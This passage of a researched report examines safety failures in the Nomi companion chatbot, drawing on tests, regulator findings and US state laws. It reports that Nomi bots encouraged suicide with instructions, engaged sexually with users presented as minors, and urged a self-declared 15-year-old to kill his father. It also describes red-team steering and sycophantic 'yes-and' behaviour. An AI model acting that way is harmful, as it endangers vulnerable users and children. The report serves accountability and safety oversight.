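Other writers soon picked up Guo's story. In *Chatbots and agency*, Raicu based an ethics case study at Santa Clara University on it. At Futurism, Harrison Dupré called the company's response "a wild reaction" and asked whether highway guardrails would count as censoring the road.

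Futurism's headline claimed that Nomi's creator "Says It Was Working as Intended", but Glimpse AI did not say that in either reply. In its email to Guo, the company implied the opposite by treating the conversation as an example of someone getting round the bot's training and by talking about hardening the bot's defences. Harrison Dupré also wrote that the company "declined to take action". The support reply reads as dismissive, but it contains no outright refusal, and Guo could not establish what the company had done because Cardinell never answered the question.

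## What later tests and regulators found

Guo had asked Glimpse AI what guardrails Nomi had, but Cardinell did not answer. An Australian regulator eventually got answers because it had the legal power to demand them. Before that, two people in Australia tested the app.

### Two more tests

Ciriello, the University of Sydney researcher, tested Nomi in early 2025 after a member of the public emailed examples of harmful output that went well beyond what the press had reported. Ciriello opened an account with a fake birth date and a throwaway email address, posed as a 45-year-old man and created a 16-year-old character for an explicit role-play. The bot agreed to lower the character's age to eight. When Ciriello feigned guilt and suicidal thoughts, it encouraged suicide and gave detailed instructions. It also supported Ciriello's stated wish to take other people along. The conversation took less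 than 90 minutes and stayed within the free daily allowance.

Ciriello steered the bot much harder than Nowatzki had steered Crystal, so the test is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see. But it does show a gap in the safeguards, because software could have rejected a sexual character with a stated age of 16 before the first message, without having to judge a conversation. Glimpse AI later told eSafety that it blocked certain keywords and descriptions to stop users creating characters who presented as minors. That answer covered July to September 2025, so either the company added the block after Ciriello's test or Ciriello's description got past it.

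The Conversation published Ciriello's article in April 2025 and printed Glimpse AI's response in full. The company described Nomi as an adult-only app and wrote that multiple users had told it "very directly" that Nomi saved their lives. It wrote that all major language models "can be easily jailbroken" and called the test a "bad-faith jailbreak attempt". It inferred bad faith because Ciriello's side had refused its request for evidence. According to an editor's note, The Conversation had sent a detailed summary but withheld the full transcript to protect Ciriello's confidentiality and limit legal liability.

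The company's complaint was fair, because a developer can do much less with a summary than with a transcript, but refusing to share a transcript is weak evidence of bad faith. Glimpse AI had also written of "malicious users" in February, although Nowatzki had posted his screenshots on its own Discord server. The company called the app "adult-only", but Google's Android store rated it for ages 12 and over at the time, according to Ciriello. Apple's UK listing for Nomi now gives 18+. The claim about saved lives may well be true, as may the same claim by Replika users. But an app can help many people and still encourage suicide in some conversations, and the company gave no figures for either.

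The second tester was Samuel McCarthy, an IT professional from the state of Victoria, who gave a screen recording to triple j hack, a current affairs programme on Australian public radio. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1212* dates the case to 20 September 2025. ABC's *'We should kill him'* (2025) reports that McCarthy gave his Nomi an interest in violence and knives, then posed as a 15-year-old to see whether anything protected under-age users. He wrote that he hated his father and sometimes wanted to kill him, and the bot agreed at once. He told it this was real life and his father was asleep upstairs. The bot urged him to go ahead, told him how, and suggested filming it. It also sent him sexual messages and told him it "did not care" that he was under-age.

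An interest in knives makes a violent reply more likely. What followed is harder to excuse, because McCarthy had told the bot his age and that he was not role-playing. Cardinell had said the company trusted a Nomi to read the situation, and McCarthy had described the situation plainly.

Glimpse AI did not respond to ABC's request for comment. It had responded to an earlier triple j hack investigation, which heard that chatbots including ChatGPT and Nomi had encouraged young Australians to take their own lives. The company said then that it had recently improved its core AI. ABC does not say whether McCarthy made his recording before or after those improvements.

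### Answers under legal notice

On 16 October 2025, eSafety sent legal notices to Glimpse AI and three other companion companies, Character.AI, Chai and Chub AI. A company that failed to answer risked court proceedings and penalties of up to A$825,000 a day. The questions were about protecting children, but many of the answers describe safeguards that would apply to adults too, such as staffing, testing, and checks on messages and replies. eSafety published its findings on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Glimpse.AI (Nomi) compliance* (2026).

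There is no evidence that the notice was a response to Guo's story, and Nowatzki does not appear in eSafety's findings. eSafety wrote that its choice of companies did not in itself indicate its level of concern about them. It described the four as among the most popular companion services for Australian children.

The answers cover July to September 2025, at least five months after Guo's story. On self-harm, the four companies compared as follows.

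| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of models with no check on users' messages for self-harm | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
| Confirmed user reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | no figure | 2 |

Glimpse AI said it reported zero safety staff because none of its seven staff worked only on safety, although the company did spend staff time on it. Chai's figure of 6.5 included engineers who spent up to 40% of their time on safety, so the two companies may have counted differently.

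Nomi's two reports are weak evidence that its chatbots were safe. eSafety asked only for reports that the company had confirmed as breaches of its terms of service. When eSafety sent the notices, Nomi's terms mentioned unlawful and pornographic material but did not specifically prohibit using the app to generate instructions for suicide or self-harm. A company with such terms will confirm few breaches, however its bots behave. Nomi also had far fewer users than Character.AI.

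The answer about checks on users' messages is the most relevant to Nowatzki's case. Glimpse AI did not check messages for self-harm on half of the models behind Nomi, including the proprietary model, which presumably writes the conversation. eSafety does not give the number of models, but its percentages fit a total of six: one proprietary model, four commercial ones and one that volunteers had fine-tuned. The keyword lists Glimpse AI described were for image and video models.

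A request for a picture of self-harm could therefore trigger a filter, but telling the companion about wanting to die apparently could not. When the filter caught an image request, the app advised the user to stop and saved the details for later testing. It did not direct the user to help, which was the minimum Nowatzki had asked for.

Glimpse AI relied on the model itself to detect distress, but it had little data to show that this worked as well as a separate tool. It told eSafety that error rates for some of its tools had been available more than a year earlier, but that it no longer recorded them. It did not know the rates for other tools. In some cases it said it used red-teaming as a check.

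### A contradiction over checks on replies

The findings are less clear about whether software checked the bots' replies. eSafety states in its text that Nomi did not check replies for self-harm on 17% of its models, but in the description beneath its chart, 17% is the share Nomi did check and 83% is the share it did not. If there were six models, either one or five went unchecked.

The figures for pornography conflict in the same way, with 33% unchecked in the text and 67% under the chart. eSafety appears to have swapped the checked and unchecked shares in one of the two places. The split for child sexual abuse material is even, so a swap there would not be visible. The higher unchecked figure seems more likely, because the only output filter eSafety describes Nomi using is a keyword list for child sexual abuse material, but the published findings do not establish which is correct.

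### What Glimpse AI said it had done

The company reported that it had red-teamed some but not all of its models, and that thousands of beta testers had tested its proprietary model for self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It also said it had held back models that failed its self-harm checks. That would be a real safeguard if the checks were demanding, but nothing published shows what a model had to do to pass.

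Glimpse AI also used a classifier to detect self-harm while training its models on people's preferences between replies, but it ran no such classifier on messages to its main model. There may have been a practical reason, since a classifier good enough for sorting training data could still raise too many false alarms in live conversations or slow them down.

After the reporting period, the company added a "hidden, always present, and expanded" instruction to the "Boundaries" section of every Nomi, telling it to reject encouragement of self-harm. The instruction directly addresses what Erin and Crystal did. It was easy to add, and users presumably cannot delete it from a character's settings. But it works only if the model follows it, and it does not provide a crisis referral. eSafety lists better detection of self-harm material among the changes that Nomi had made or intended to make, but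 gives no date for it.

eSafety did not verify any of this. The admissions are probably more reliable than the claims, since a company has nothing to gain by falsely telling a regulator that it gives no crisis referrals. It does have a reason to describe its testing generously. Someone could check the hidden instruction fairly easily by repeating Nowatzki's Crystal test many times, and eSafety's findings include no such check.

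### Letters from the attorneys general

American officials had also written to the company. On 25 August 2025, Attorneys General of 44 jurisdictions (2025) told 13 addressees, including Microsoft, Google and "Nomi AI" in Baltimore, that they would use every power they had to protect children from predatory AI products. Internal Meta documents that had approved AI assistants flirting with children prompted the letter, which also cites lawsuits involving Google and Character.AI. It does not mention Nowatzki or describe anything a Nomi did.

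On 9 December the Attorneys General (2025) sent the same companies a second letter, this time about adults as well as children. They also wrote about sycophancy, in which a model "single-mindedly pursues human approval". This is close to the fault Nowatzki had called "yes-and". They blamed it partly on training with human feedback, which Glimpse AI also used.

The letter asked companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. These included safety tests before release, independent audits, a permanent on-screen warning about harmful output, and a named executive responsible for safety. The letter made no exception for small companies, though this is a lot to ask of one with seven staff. It asked companies to prevent output on children's accounts that encourages self-harm, and to publish a protocol on whether and when they would report conversations about self-harm to mental health professionals,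 the police or parents. It did not ask for the helpline message or the hard stop that Nowatzki wanted.

In the letter, the attorneys general argued that existing laws might apply, including those that require companies to warn users and those that bar the sale of defective products. They also noted that coercing someone into suicide is a crime in many states and that developers might be accountable for what their models produce. This letter does not mention Nowatzki either, and it is unclear whether Glimpse AI replied.

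### California's law and Nowatzki's two requests

California went further by making some safeguards compulsory in *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, three days before eSafety sent its notices. The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Nomi closely fits that description. The law applies to any company that makes such a chatbot available to someone in California.

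Under the law, a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol on its website and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Nomi's terms limited the company's liability for AI-related harm to $100, according to Ciriello.

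Nowatzki had asked for a hard stop and, at the very least, a 988 message with each response. The law requires a similar notice but does not specify that it must accompany every reply. It does not require a hard stop, so a bot may keep talking after a user mentions suicide, which is compatible with Glimpse AI's argument against blocking whole conversations. But the law prohibits the company's practice of giving no referral at all.

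If the law were applied to Nowatzki's conversations, his plain statement to Erin that he would be killing himself should trigger a referral, since the law makes no exception for role-play. His earlier remark about wanting to be where Erin was is less clear, because the law does not define what counts as expressing suicidal thoughts. Crystal's unprompted messages did not follow any new statement from him that could trigger a referral, but the duty to prevent suicide content could still cover them because it applies to what the bot produces.

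However, the law requires a protocol, and a company could have a reasonable one that sometimes fails. Nowatzki would probably have struggled to sue, because he was testing the bot and would have had to show an injury.

New York has a similar law that also requires a crisis referral, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that by 2026 nearly a dozen states required companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and connect users to help. Attorneys general usually enforce these laws, though users can also sue in several states, including California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. None of the laws includes Nowatzki's hard stop, a point at which a chatbot must end the conversation, and Hanson treats the lack of a threshold as a source of uncertainty for companies.

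Hanson worries more about detection. Several states require "evidence-based methods", but Hanson knows of no highly accurate method that works at scale outside a clinic. Language models recognise explicit statements fairly well but are inconsistent with vague ones. In one test, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, without any plan. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no help. A companion chatbot months into a story about the afterlife seems at least as likely to make that mistake.

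Detecting risk also intrudes on privacy, because a company has to analyse intimate conversations and draw conclusions about a user's mental health. Some states treat such conclusions as protected health data. This is awkward for Glimpse AI, which promoted its app on privacy, although it was already training its models on users' conversations.

### Nomi's safeguards and enforcement by December 2026

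Glimpse AI's answers to eSafety are the latest detailed account of Nomi's safeguards. It is unclear whether the company has since added a crisis referral or changed its terms to prohibit suicide instructions. eSafety's guide to the app links to Nomi's terms, complaints policy and support options. It has no link to a suicide protocol of the kind California requires, but the guide is for Australian families, so the company may still have one.

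Australia also has binding rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, most of which took effect on 9 March 2026. They require companion chatbots either to stop generating age-inappropriate material or to check users' ages. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said they also require chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information. A company that breaches a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. In response to the earlier notice, Glimpse AI had committed to "implementing further age assurance functionality", but eSafety did not say what that would involve.

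Two months after the codes began, eSafety (2026) directed a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images, to comply. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* also has an entry dated 6 November 2026 that withholds the provider's name on public safety grounds. No enforcement action against Glimpse AI was publicly known by early December. Parliament was also considering a broader law. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house passed an amendment requiring online services to protect children from chatbots designed to simulate intimacy and encourage dependence.

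US states acted against larger companies. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). On the same day, a coalition of 40 filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They wanted any sale of the business to include protections for users. Character.AI's restrictions on what minors could do on the app were voluntary, and the states feared that a buyer could reverse them.
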